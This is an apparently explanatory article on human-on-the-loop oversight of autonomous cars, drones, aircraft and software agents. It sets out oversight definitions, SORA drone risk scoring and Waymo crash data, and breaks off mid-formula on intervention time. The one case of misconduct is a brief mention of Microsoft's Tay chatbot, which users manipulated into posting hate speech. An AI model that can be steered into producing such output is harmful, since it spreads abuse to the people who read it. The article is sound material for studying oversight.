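# Human-on-the-loop oversight of mobile autonomous AI: when people must intervene in cars, aircraft and networked agents

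## What it means to supervise a machine that normally runs itself

In human-on-the-loop oversight, a machine acts without a person approving each action, but a person supervises it and can step in. This supervisor might be the driver of a car that steers itself along a motorway, the pilot of an airliner on autopilot, the operator of a drone on a programmed route, or an engineer monitoring many software agents. The supervisor intervenes by changing, stopping or taking over what the machine is doing.

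Human-on-the-loop oversight lies between human-in-the-loop control, in which the machine acts only after a person approves, and human-out-of-the-loop operation, in which nobody supervises the machine while it runs. Companies and armed forces choose the middle arrangement because they want both a machine's speed and a person's judgment, but they do not always get both. The supervisor may notice a problem too late to prevent it, or send a command that never reaches the machine. The practical questions are therefore when a person must intervene and whether that person still can.

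### One drone under three arrangements

Suppose a delivery drone is carrying a parcel across a town. A crane that isn't on the drone's map blocks the route, and the onboard software computes a detour over a school playground.

Under the first arrangement, the drone sends the proposed detour to an operator and hovers until the operator approves it. Under the second, it flies the detour immediately, while the operator sees the new route on a screen and can order the drone to hold, turn back or land. Under the third, it also flies the detour immediately, but the company has assigned nobody to watch, so the playground on its route may go unnoticed until someone reads the flight log a week later.

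If the operator goes to lunch, the parcel arrives late in the first case, because a machine with a person in the loop stops when that person does nothing. In the second case the person is on the loop, so the drone continues unless they intervene, and it flies over the playground as it does in the third.

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, draws the same distinction in its *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022). On its scale, a system with a human in the loop acts if the person agrees, a system with a human on the loop acts unless the person vetoes, and a system with a human out of the loop acts without human involvement. The lowest level covers systems that can only make recommendations.

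*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) gives a stricter definition, based on cause and effect. A person is on the loop if the process by default produces a decision that takes effect without them, and if in at least one possible run of the process they prevent, modify or override that decision. If the decision needs their sign-off to take effect, they are in the loop. An operator who approves four hundred detours a day without reading them is therefore still in the loop, because the definition depends on the person's causal role and not on how well they perform it.

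The definition also applies to a decision process rather than a machine, so one operator can be in the loop for take-off, which needs their approval, and on the loop for the route.

### Where the phrase comes from

The loop is a control loop, in which a sensor measures something, a controller computes a response, an actuator carries it out, and the sensor measures the result. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of the vocabulary, traces the human in the loop to a diagram by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and colleagues that places a person in such a loop. Sheridan, a professor at MIT, called the wider arrangement supervisory control, in which one or more people program a computer from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer itself runs the loop that controls the physical process.

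Supervision was attractive for remote machines because of communication delay. When a distant person steers directly, every correction has to cross the communication link, and delay can make the motion unstable. Delay is less of a problem if the machine makes the fast corrections itself, because it then only slows the rate at which the person can assign tasks and check results.

The phrase "on the loop" came into military use later. It appears in the US Air Force's *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009), which predicted that people would move from making decisions to monitoring them. According to Engadget's *US Air Force says decision-making attack drones will be here by 2047* (2009), the plan said people would watch decisions being carried out and keep the authority and ability to override them. The US Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014) replaced the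 plan five years later, but the phrase remained in use.

By then, the person's role in the loop differed between fields. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) distinguishes three traditions. In aviation, the person prevents unintended harm; in weapons, the person authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, the person's responses become training material. *Humanwashing* adds that in everyday speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means sending them news, which gives them no control. The paper concludes that placing a human in, on or next to the loop tells a reader little about who controls what. This is a fair criticism of the phrase on its own, and the published definitions support it.

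### Watching, or only reachable

All the definitions allow the person on the loop to intervene in some way, but they differ over what that person does the rest of the time.

Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, describe a fairly busy supervisor who receives status updates from the autonomous system, sees the state of the aircraft or spacecraft under control, and gives guidance while the system acts. They reserve "out of the loop" for cases such as a craft with which regular communication is impossible.

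*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), an assessment catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, accepts that a person on the loop cannot intervene at all times or at every point, provided they can correct, override or compensate for the decision afterwards. Its examples are spam filters, fraud detectors and automated credit decisions. Elsewhere it describes human supervision as continuing whenever the application is operating and including the power to switch it off. The two passages are in tension. This hardly matters for a spam filter, because a person can recover a lost email the next day. But supervision of a moving machine loses most of its purpose if the person can act only afterwards, because nobody can undo a collision.

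*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) defines a person as on the loop if they supervise a system that does not usually need their intervention to keep working. It defines someone who rarely or never monitors the system as out of the loop. An on-call engineer who looks at the screen only when a phone rings might fit either definition.

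Sources also disagree about who starts the intervention. In *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025), the supervisor must intervene on their own judgment, not at the system's request. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), the person on the loop monitors coding agents "by alert or dashboard" and intervenes only on exceptions, so the system can in effect request intervention by sending an alert.

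Working designs tend towards the second view. *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring* (2025) describes a drone with an on-the-loop interface designed to work without constant attention, although the operator can watch live video throughout. The software computes a vigilance score and compares it with a threshold, which the operator can set from 0.1 to 0.9. An indicator turns yellow when the score reaches half the threshold. When the score passes the threshold, the indicator turns red and a chime sounds. If the score stays above the threshold for more than ten seconds, a prompt begins to flash.

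The disagreement matters because the two kinds of supervisor catch different failures. A supervisor who is only reachable depends on the machine to detect its own problems. If the delivery drone's software misclassifies the playground as an empty car park, it raises no alert, because nothing in its data indicates a problem. A supervisor watching the video might see the children. Both supervisors can override a machine that acts by default, so it is reasonable to call both "on the loop", as long as one specifies which kind.

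People also struggle to apply such scales consistently to real systems. When the OECD tested its framework, 151 respondents each classified one of seven AI systems. Average agreement was 56 percent on the system's level of autonomy and 58 percent on the degree of human involvement, with three possible answers to each question. The Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero was the only system for which more than 65 percent of respondents chose the same level of autonomy. None of the seven was a vehicle or a robot, so the results are not direct evidence about cars or drones, but they are a reason to distrust a label on a data sheet that comes without an explanation.

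### Four conditions for real supervision

To supervise a machine effectively, a person must be able to observe and understand what it is doing, decide in time whether to intervene, and make that decision take effect. A company can appoint a supervisor who lacks these abilities and so is unable to prevent anything.

The drone operator can fall short on any one of these. If the video has frozen, they observe nothing. If the video works but the screen shows the detour as a coloured line without a reason, they cannot tell whether the drone is sensibly avoiding a crane or has a sensor fault. They may understand the problem only once the drone is over the playground. Or they may press "land" promptly when the radio link is down or the company has never given them permission to use that command.

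Philosophers and psychologists have reached a similar list using a different approach. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) holds that a person oversees effectively if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to change the outcome. Epistemic access means observing and understanding the situation well enough. Self-control, as *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explains it, includes the ability to keep one's attention on the task. Researchers have long studied whether supervisors who are rarely needed can do this.

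Sterz and colleagues do not list time as a separate condition, presumably because a person who is too late lacks causal power anyway. That is good enough for a loan application, but for a machine in motion it hides the most common difficulty, so time should be listed separately. The observe-understand-decide-effect list takes their fourth condition, fitting intentions, for granted. An operator whose bonus shrinks with every halted delivery may meet all four conditions on that list and still let the drone fly on.

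Hobbs and Li recommend putting a person on the loop where human decision-making may be too slow to approve every action. But a veto also requires a human decision, so this can only work if dangerous situations develop more slowly than routine ones, or if the supervisor sees them coming.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, turn the conditions into questions an auditor could ask in a control room. They describe oversight as a cycle in which a person monitors, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant cues are available and the person detects them and interprets them correctly. A cue is less useful if it arrives late or originates far from the point of failure. Intervention then requires a person with the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is feasible at that moment. They also warn that badly designed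 oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. This suggests that people notice when their supervision is nominal. The study measured only perceptions, so it cannot show that choice prevents crashes.

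### Driving levels and the people who supervise

People usually describe automation in cars using the levels of driving automation in J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International. A level applies to a feature while it is switched on, so one car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in town. The operating domain in the table is the set of conditions, such as place, speed and weather, for which the maker designed the system.

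| SAE level | What the system does | What the person does | On the loop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | At most warns or helps for a moment | Drives | No |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving | No |
| 2, partial | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and corrects at any time | Yes, watching |
| 3, conditional | Does all the driving in its operating domain | May look away, must take over on request | Yes, reachable |
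| 4, high | Does all the driving in its operating domain, and handles its own failures | Nothing, inside the domain | Only if the operator adds a supervisor |
| 5, full | As Level 4, wherever a person could drive | Nothing | Only if the operator adds a supervisor |

SAE does not use the loop terms, and the last column is debatable at two levels. At Level 2, the standard makes the driver responsible for noticing and responding to hazards, which is more than overseeing. At Level 3, the person mainly waits for a request, which would disqualify them under the definition in *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services*. But they can take the wheel at any time, which satisfies the OECD's definition. The general AI standard ISO/IEC 22989, as reproduced by Gipiškis and colleagues, has a similar middle level, also called conditional automation, with an outside agent "ready to take over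 when necessary".

Seven kinds of supervisor matter for cars and aircraft:

- The driver of a partly automated car sits at the wheel at Level 2 and corrects the system on their own initiative.
- The fallback user sits in a Level 3 car and must resume driving after a takeover request, which is the system's demand that a person take control.
- The safety driver is a trained employee in a test vehicle. The developers hope the vehicle will eventually need nobody, and until then the safety driver catches its mistakes.
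- The remote assistant sends information or advice to a driverless car, for instance that it may pass a blocked lane, while the onboard system goes on driving. (A distant person who steers or brakes is doing remote driving, which is a different job.)
- The onboard pilot monitors the autopilot and can disconnect it.
- The remote pilot commands an uncrewed aircraft from elsewhere, over a radio link.
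- The fleet supervisor oversees several machines at once and attends to whichever one has a problem.

These people do different work even when they share a label. Gaube and colleagues separate handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence, from error detection, in which the person must first notice the failure. The fallback user mostly does handover, while the safety driver mostly does error detection, which Gaube and colleagues rank as more demanding. The remote assistant can change category during a shift. If a car has stopped and will not move until the assistant confirms a path, the assistant is in the loop for that decision.

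In aircraft, software sometimes supervises the human pilot. Hobbs and Li describe the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force brought into its F-16 fighters in 2014. The system monitors the aircraft's position relative to the ground and, if a crash is imminent, rolls the wings level and pulls up. By Hobbs and Li's 2023 count, it had saved 13 pilots. Its designers set it to act later than a human pilot would, so that it does not interfere with the mission. A human supervisor who planned to wait that long would often act too late. Aviation has no direct counterpart to the SAE table, though EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, sorts AI applications into levels of its own.

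### Mobile containers and networked agents

In all these cases, the AI is inside a mobile container, a moving machine that it controls, such as a car, a drone or a warehouse robot. A fixed system is an AI-controlled installation that stays in one place, such as a robot arm behind a factory fence. The distinction affects even the simplest intervention, cutting the power, which usually stops the fenced arm but makes a drone fall.

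Some mobile machines also act together. The term "networked mobile agent" has two senses, partly because of the word "agent". Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no standard definition of it: OpenAI describes agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks for a user, while Anthropic stresses that a language model directs its own process and use of tools. "Mobile" is also ambiguous, since tests of software agents commonly use it for tasks on a phone.

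A networked mobile agent can be a moving machine that coordinates with others over a network, such as one drone in a swarm. Its supervisor has to follow the group's behaviour as well as the machine's own. The term can also mean a software program that can run on several computers or move between them. People already supervise software agents in more than one way. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* found a human approval step in 36 percent of the written agent specifications in a public collection, mostly for actions that were destructive, financial, external or on a live system. To stop an agent during an action that needs no approval, a person must first know which machine it is running on.

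## Why movement raises the assessed risk

Engineers define risk as the probability of a harmful event combined with its severity. The usual argument for assessing an AI in a car or drone more strictly than one in a fixed system is that movement raises both. The argument has six premises: a moving mass carries energy, the machine comes near people who never accepted the risk, its surroundings change, nobody can put a fence around it, its supervisor may depend on a radio link, and switching it off may not make it safe. Each premise is true of only some mobile machines, and most are also true of some fixed systems.

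### Energy

The kinetic energy of a moving object is half its mass times the square of its speed. At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), a 2,000 kg car carries about 180 kilojoules (kJ). At 65 mph (29.1 metres per second), it carries about 844 kJ. The speed has a little more than doubled, but the energy is 4.7 times as great. The brakes must remove all of this energy to stop the car. In a crash, the car and whatever it hits absorb the energy that is left.

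Kinetic energy increases with the square of speed, so slow machines have very little. A 50 kg delivery robot on a pavement at 4 mph has about 80 joules, less than a two-thousandth of what the car has at 30 mph. Height matters too. A 10 kg drone hovering at 100 metres has no kinetic energy, but if its motors stop, it hits the ground with nearly 10 kJ, minus whatever it loses to air resistance.

Fixed systems can hold far more energy than any of these. The car's 844 kJ is roughly the heat from burning 20 grams of petrol, while a chemical plant may store thousands of tonnes of fuel. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts systems into three energy levels. It puts transport at the medium level, alongside small factories and mining, and puts space travel, nuclear power and some chemical plants at the high level. So the amount of energy doesn't separate mobile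 systems from fixed ones. The premise is stronger if it concerns how the energy is released. A plant's fuel normally stays in its tanks unless something breaks, whereas a car in good working order can release its energy into whatever is in front of it if the software steers it the wrong way.

### People who never accepted the risk

A pedestrian on a crossing has not agreed to be near an autonomous car, unlike a worker beside a robot arm, who has been trained and has, at least on paper, agreed to work there.

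Drone authorities take this difference into account. JARUS, a group of aviation authorities from many countries, publishes the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method for deciding how much evidence a drone operator must supply before flying. JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) sets a target of fewer than one death per million flight hours among uninvolved people on the ground. The target excludes people who take part in the operation, who should have accepted the risk by informed consent.

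Williams and Yampolskiy divide possible victims into four groups: operators, other staff and users, unrelated bystanders, and future generations. They consider harm to the last two groups a much greater ethical concern, because these people cannot distance themselves from the risk and may not know about it. They hold that a system that could cause significant harm to these groups needs an ethics committee to stay in operation.

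People near a mobile AI system may not have accepted its risk, but neither did families who live next to a refinery, and human drivers already expose pedestrians to cars. Automation can also take a person out of danger. Yu, Hulse and Irshad (2024) point out in *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation*, a white paper from the US Department of Transportation, that a fully automated vehicle needs no operator on board who could be hurt when it fails.

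Movement does make one difference here, because a drone company cannot know in advance who will be under its route. The refinery's owner knows where its neighbours live, so it can warn them, practise evacuations with them and pay them compensation.

### Changing surroundings

An AI that works well in the conditions it was trained and tested in may fail in others. A moving machine can take itself into unfamiliar conditions, as when a car that can steer itself only on motorways reaches the end of one, or a drone flies into fog. Yu and colleagues write that automated systems may outperform people at a well-defined task such as cruise control, but are often worse at choosing the right task in a complex setting such as city driving. They also think such systems cope less well with the unexpected, because the systems lack a person's general intelligence.

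Insurers have a similar problem, because a driverless fleet's claims record in one city may be a poor guide to its claims in the next. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) is about how to price a fleet's liability when its operating domain changes.

A system that stays in one place can still become unstable. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a fault called bursting, which engineers met in adaptive controllers in the 1970s and 1980s. An adaptive controller estimates the properties of the equipment it controls and adjusts itself accordingly. If its surroundings vary too little for a long time, the incoming data contain too little information to keep those estimates accurate, and the estimates drift. After months of working well, the controller suddenly begins to oscillate. The oscillation supplies new information, the estimates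 recover, and the system settles down again. An operator who has never seen this before cannot make sense of it.

An operator can also limit the variety of conditions a mobile machine encounters by keeping it on certain roads or grounding it in bad weather. The case that movement raises risk therefore depends on how likely the machine is to leave its operating domain and whether it can detect that it has done so.

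### Fences

A robot arm bolted to the floor can reach only a fixed volume, so a factory can enclose it. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, covers such arms. Traditionally, the enclosure is a guard with an interlocked gate, which stops the arm when someone opens it. The standard also allows people and arms to share a space if the arm limits its speed, keeps its distance from people or limits the force it can apply.

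ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, such as automated forklifts. Trucks like these often share aisles with people on foot, so protection depends on sensors that detect a person in the truck's path, on brakes that stop it in time, and on zones that the site operator prepares and marks. R15.08, an American standard for industrial mobile robots, also covers a moving platform with an arm on top, which has the hazards of both. (The EU's Machinery Regulation has its own requirements for autonomous mobile machinery.)

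A steel barrier can protect people from a fixed arm, but a mobile machine relies on a sensor and a brake that have to work on every trip. Some sites can still keep people away from mobile machines. A warehouse can close whole aisles to people, and a mine can close a haul road to everything except its driverless trucks. The argument that movement raises risk is strongest on public roads and pavements and in open airspace, where nobody can keep everyone else out.

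### Radio links and off switches

A distant supervisor of a moving machine usually needs a radio link, which can fade, lag or be jammed. A pilot in the cockpit controls the aircraft directly, and the supervisor of a fixed machine can use a cable. An unreliable link matters most when the person is on the loop, because a drone that acts by default carries on when the link fails, but the supervisor can no longer veto its actions.

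However, the link exists because the supervisor is somewhere else, not because the machine moves. An unstaffed pumping station may well have a link, and a car with a driver inside doesn't need one. A vehicle that can handle its own failures also keeps driving safely without the link, at least for a while.

The last premise is that a moving system can be hard to turn off safely. Williams and Yampolskiy rate a system's correctability as high if an operator can turn the AI off without disrupting the system or if a backup can take over quickly. It is low if the system cannot do without the AI and has no alternative to it. A drone that loses power falls, and a car that stops in a motorway lane becomes a hazard. Williams and Yampolskiy mention an AI-controlled helicopter that switches to a separate hovering program when it flies too low or too fast. It needs this second program because it cannot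 fly safely without a controller.

Many fixed systems also cannot be made safe by switching them off. Turning off the controller that cools a nuclear reactor does not make the reactor safe, and a regional power grid needs continuous balancing. By contrast, a cleaning robot that loses power in a corridor is only in the way. Williams and Yampolskiy recommend a backup that does not use AI where correctability is low and the system cannot go offline, whether or not the system moves.

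### How drone authorities score movement

SORA is worth following step by step because it quantifies several of these premises. EASA's *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) added version 2.5 to the EU's accepted ways of complying with its drone rules. The United Kingdom has its own version, effective 23 April 2025 according to sUAS News' *Publication of CAP722B Edition 5, UK SORA AMC/GM and RPC AMC/GM* (2025).

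The operator first finds the intrinsic ground risk class, a number from 1 to 10, which depends on the size of the drone, its maximum speed and the number of people below. Size means the wingspan of a fixed-wing drone or the greatest distance between blade tips on a multicopter. If a route crosses areas with different population densities, the densest one counts. These are the values for the three smallest sizes:

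| People per km² below | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled ground | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | Not covered |

Controlled ground is an area where the operator ensures that only people involved in the flight are present. Drones of 250 grams or less that fly no faster than 25 m/s are always in class 1.

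A survey drone with a 3-metre wingspan and a top speed of 35 m/s has a ground risk class of 6 when it flies over a suburb with fewer than 5,000 people per square kilometre. The operator may subtract points for measures that reduce the danger. If the drone is not expected to break through the roof of a house, the operator subtracts one point because people indoors are sheltered. A parachute that meets the medium standard of proof removes another, which brings the final class to 4. Each point represents roughly a tenfold reduction in risk, so the two measures together are supposed to cut it by about 99 percent.

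The next step is to rate the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft on a scale from a to d. Suppose the airspace is in class b, where encounters are unlikely but possible. A table combines the two classes into a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL), from I to VI. This flight gets SAIL III. Without the shelter and the parachute, it would get SAIL V. The same drone would get SAIL II over controlled ground in the same airspace. The higher the level, the stronger the evidence the operator must provide on 17 safety objectives, which cover areas such as design, maintenance and human error.

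Behind the level is a limit on how often the drone may go out of control. In simplified form, the expected number of deaths per hour is the rate at which control is lost, multiplied by the average number of deaths per loss. Suppose that one loss in a hundred over the suburb would kill someone. To meet the target of one death per million hours, the drone could lose control at most once in 10,000 hours. If the ground were so empty that only one loss in 100,000 would kill anyone, once in ten hours would be enough. (These two death rates are invented for the arithmetic.)

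The speed in the table is the highest the designer allows, not the speed planned for the flight. JARUS reasons that flying more slowly may not shrink the area hit in a crash, although an operator can claim separate credit for measures that limit impact speed. EASA's *Guidelines for the Assessment of the Critical Area of an Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) explains that the previous version used typical kinetic energy instead of top speed.

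Movement counts again when the operator has to show that the drone will stay inside its planned volume of air. This volume includes margins for map errors and delay. A contingency volume surrounds it, where the crew must bring the drone back if it strays, and beyond that is a buffer on the ground in case it crashes. The adjacent area lies outside the buffer and extends as far as the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 km and a maximum of 35 km. For the survey drone, which has a top speed of 35 m/s, this distance is 6.3 km.

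When a drone flies at SAIL I or II, the operator must prove containment to a low, medium or high standard, depending on how many people live and gather nearby. The method does not cover these flights in the most crowded surroundings. At SAIL V and VI, the low standard is always enough. A drone over an empty field can therefore face a stricter containment test than one over a city. This makes sense because the operator of the drone over the field has had to prove much less about keeping it under control, and the flight is safe only as long as the drone stays over the field.

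SORA leaves out damage to critical infrastructure and collisions between two drones, and these gaps matter for a comparison with fixed systems. It applies to all levels of automation, and the ground risk class is the same whether a person or an AI is flying. The class describes how much harm a crash would cause, while the quality of the software and the supervisor affects how often crashes happen, which is the other half of the calculation.

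### Scores for AI systems in general

Williams and Yampolskiy designed their scheme for any AI, mobile or not. They first rate whether a person could intervene in time, based on four factors: the delay between the AI's output and its effect, how observable the system's internal state is, how much attention people pay to the system, and how correctable a failure would be. Then they consider each thing the AI controls. To estimate the worst plausible damage, they imagine a hostile person in control of the AI.

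Two of their case studies are a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that moves around a home, and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users manipulated into posting hate speech in 2016.

| Factor | How it is rated | Roomba's movement | Tay's posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time delay | Order of magnitude | Seconds | Seconds |
| Observability | 0 (black box) to 5 (trivially understood) | 3 | 1 |
| Human attention | Hours per day, or time between checks | Weeks | Minutes |
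| Correctability | 0 (impossible) to 5 (trivial) | 5 | 2 |
| Worst damage | Money and harm to people | $200 | Lost reputation |
| System accident risk | Low, medium, high or catastrophic | Medium | Catastrophic |
| Potential damage to others | Low to catastrophic, and which people it reaches | Low, as far as users | Low, as far as users |

The system accident risk depends on coupling and complexity. Coupling is how closely the AI is tied to other components, so that trouble in one quickly reaches the next. Complexity is how hard those interactions are to follow. The risk ranges from low, when coupling is loose and interactions are simple, to catastrophic, when coupling is tight and interactions are complex. The scheme draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that tightly coupled, complex systems will eventually have accidents that their operators cannot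 understand at the time.

Movement is not a factor in this part of the scheme, and systems that move don't consistently get higher ratings. Rail transport is tightly coupled, but its interactions are simple, so it is rated medium. Chemical plants and nuclear power stations are tightly coupled and complex, so they are rated catastrophic. Tay, which had no body, is rated two levels above a robot that drives around a house.

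The potential damage to others depends on the system's energy level and the knowledge gap, which is how far use of a technology has run ahead of people's understanding of it. A medium-energy system such as a vehicle can do medium damage that reaches bystanders if the gap is small or moderate. If the gap is large, the potential damage is high and reaches future generations. Harm to future generations makes little sense for a car crash, which suggests that Williams and Yampolskiy had nuclear accidents and pollution more in mind than traffic.

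Movement still influences their ratings indirectly. They judge the Roomba moderately coupled to its surroundings because it senses and maps them constantly, so a small change in a room can greatly alter its path. The user also cannot easily tell where it will go next. The case also exposed a weakness in their damage estimate. After writing the case, they added a note about a similar robot that had tangled itself in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free. They admitted this was more harm than they had thought such a robot could do. The robot had very little energy and did its damage by reaching a person nobody expected to be there.

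*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates AI agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. It gives physical agents, such as autonomous vehicles, surgical robots and industrial automation, an illustrative total of 23 out of 36, compared with 25 for tool-using agents and 28 for autonomous software agents. Physical agents receive the top score of 3 for autonomy, authority to act and "blast radius" (how many people a failure could affect), and also for reversibility, because their actions may be impossible to undo.

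The totals do not show that a software agent is more dangerous than a car, because several of the twelve dimensions concern data and computer systems, such as how sensitive the data is and how it could leak, and a car scores low on most of these. Liu and colleagues say that scoring is subjective and that ARC currently works best for finance and healthcare. No dimension measures speed, mass or movement, and a stationary assembly robot is in the same class as a robotaxi.

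Their final tiers avoid some of this problem, because a score of 3 on any dimension puts a system in the highest tier. Physical agents, autonomous software and tool-using agents are all in that tier. So are systems that only advise people, because some of them handle regulated data.

The rubric also accounts for human supervision, giving an agent 3 for autonomy if it has no real-time oversight and 2 if a person is on the loop. A supervisor would therefore lower the physical agent's total from 23 to 22, but the agent would remain in the highest tier because of its other three top scores. This seems right, since a person's ability to intervene does not make a collision any more reversible. Yu and colleagues add that shared control combines the hazards of people and automation with new ones from their interaction. They do not think this necessarily increases the overall risk, since people and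 automation can also compensate for each other.

### When the fixed system is more dangerous

Comparing a slow robot with a large fixed installation is the simplest test of the claim that movement raises risk. Williams and Yampolskiy give the example of an AI component that controls cooling in a nuclear plant to show how hard it is to estimate maximum damage. One analyst might put the worst outcome at a lost day of work, because a backup will take over. Another might assume that the backup also fails and expect the loss of the core. A third might assume that containment fails too and conclude that a meltdown could harm millions. Even the loss of the core would be far worse than anything a pavement robot could do.

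Fixed systems can also endanger people through the moving machines they direct. Yu and colleagues count traffic signals and air traffic control as infrastructure, separate from vehicles. A faulty signal controller, though fixed in place, could show green in two directions and send dozens of cars into a junction at once.

So the claim about mobile and fixed systems holds only if other things are equal, above all the energy involved and the number of people exposed.

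### When the driverless car crashes less

The other test compares a driverless car with the human-driven car it replaces. Both have similar mass and speed and use the same streets, so their movement is roughly the same and the comparison is mainly between the drivers.

Most of the evidence is about Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Researchers compare crashes per mile, because a company with more cars on the road reports more crashes. The latest peer-reviewed crash-rate study that *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites is by Kusano and colleagues (2025) and covers 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. It extends their earlier study of 7.1 million miles, which compared the rate of crashes that companies must report to the US road safety regulator with benchmarks for human drivers. The earlier study found that Waymo's rate was 80 percent lower than the human benchmark for crashes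 with any reported injury and 55 percent lower for police-reported crashes. It corrected for vehicle type, road type and crashes that human drivers never report.

The larger study sorted crashes into eleven types. According to Waymo, the rate of injury crashes at intersections was 96 percent below the human benchmark. The rate of crashes that injured pedestrians was 92 percent lower, and the rates for cyclists and motorcyclists were both 82 percent lower. The comparison counts every crash regardless of fault, including those in which a human driver hit a stationary robotaxi.

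These differences are large, but the study's design has limits. The study is part of Waymo's own research programme, although *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted it after peer review. The benchmark is an average of human drivers, some of them drunk or tired and many in older cars. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles partly addresses the concern about older cars. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Waymo had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers overall. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were still 86 and 90 percent, so newer cars explain only a small part of the gap.

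Location is a more serious limit. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars in these data drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The results therefore apply only to that operating domain and do not show how the same software would perform on an unmapped country lane in snow.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* offers a partial check that does not use mileage. It compares the mix of crash types among driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, covering every company that had to report them, with the mix among human drivers. If intersection crashes fall by more than crashes in general, they should make up a smaller share of the crashes that remain, and the two approaches do agree on the direction of the difference. But the mix of crash types does not show how many crashes there were, so it cannot confirm the size of the reduction.

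Waymo has since published larger figures. In June 2026, it reported 94 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers over more than 220 million miles (Waymo, 2026). Its data page (Waymo) now covers about 271 million miles to the end of June 2026 and gives a reduction of 95 percent, or 55 fewer such crashes. This implies about 3 crashes for Waymo, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent, assuming that the crashes are independent and the benchmark is exact.

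Deaths are rarer still. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would average less than one fatal crash over the 56.7 million miles in the peer-reviewed study, so the study cannot show whether driverless cars kill fewer people. Over 271 million miles, human drivers would average three or four, so even a driverless record with no fatal crashes would be only just distinguishable from luck. The national rate also includes rural roads, which are absent from Waymo's data.

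The evidence on injuries is good enough to show that putting an AI in a moving vehicle does not necessarily increase risk. A Waymo car at 30 mph has as much energy as any other car of its weight at that speed, but it injures people less often in the places where it operates. The data do not show how much of this difference is due to human supervision, because they compare the whole service, including its remote staff, with ordinary drivers.

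### What belongs to movement itself

If a warehouse robot has an arm on a wheeled base, bolting the base to the floor isolates the effect of movement, because the software, the arm and the supervisor stay the same.

Some hazards remain when the machine is fixed in place. The software can still misread camera images, and the arm can still hit someone who comes too close. The radio link may also remain if the supervisor is in another building, although a cable could now replace it. These hazards come from the complexity of the task, the arm's power and the supervisor's distance, so an assessor would be wrong to attribute them to mobility.

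Movement adds other hazards, which disappear or become much easier to manage when the robot is fixed in place. A fixed robot doesn't have the energy of its own travel. The people and objects within its reach are the same from day to day, so the company can fence the area, train everyone who works there and test the software where it will be used. The company also knows in advance where the robot will stop, whereas a robot on wheels might lose power in front of a fire exit.

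How much each part matters depends on the machine. The pavement robot has very little energy, and almost all its added risk comes from its changing reach. A car on a motorway has enough energy to kill, and stopping in the wrong lane is also dangerous. In SORA, the people a drone can reach add much more to the score than a moderate increase in its size and speed. Going from the smallest and slowest class of drone to the 3-metre, 35 m/s class adds one point over a suburb, while moving that larger drone from controlled ground to the suburb adds five.

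## How much time a human has to intervene

A moving machine keeps travelling while its supervisor thinks. At 65 mph a car travels 29 metres every second, so if a driver needs three seconds to understand a problem, the car travels 87 metres before the driver acts. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, describe human control as the capacity to make informed choices "within adequate timeframes". How much time is adequate depends on the machine, and for a moving one it can be calculated.

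### What has to fit into the time budget

A supervisor can prevent harm only if

time budget ≥ detection + understanding + decision + latency in both directions + manoeuvre

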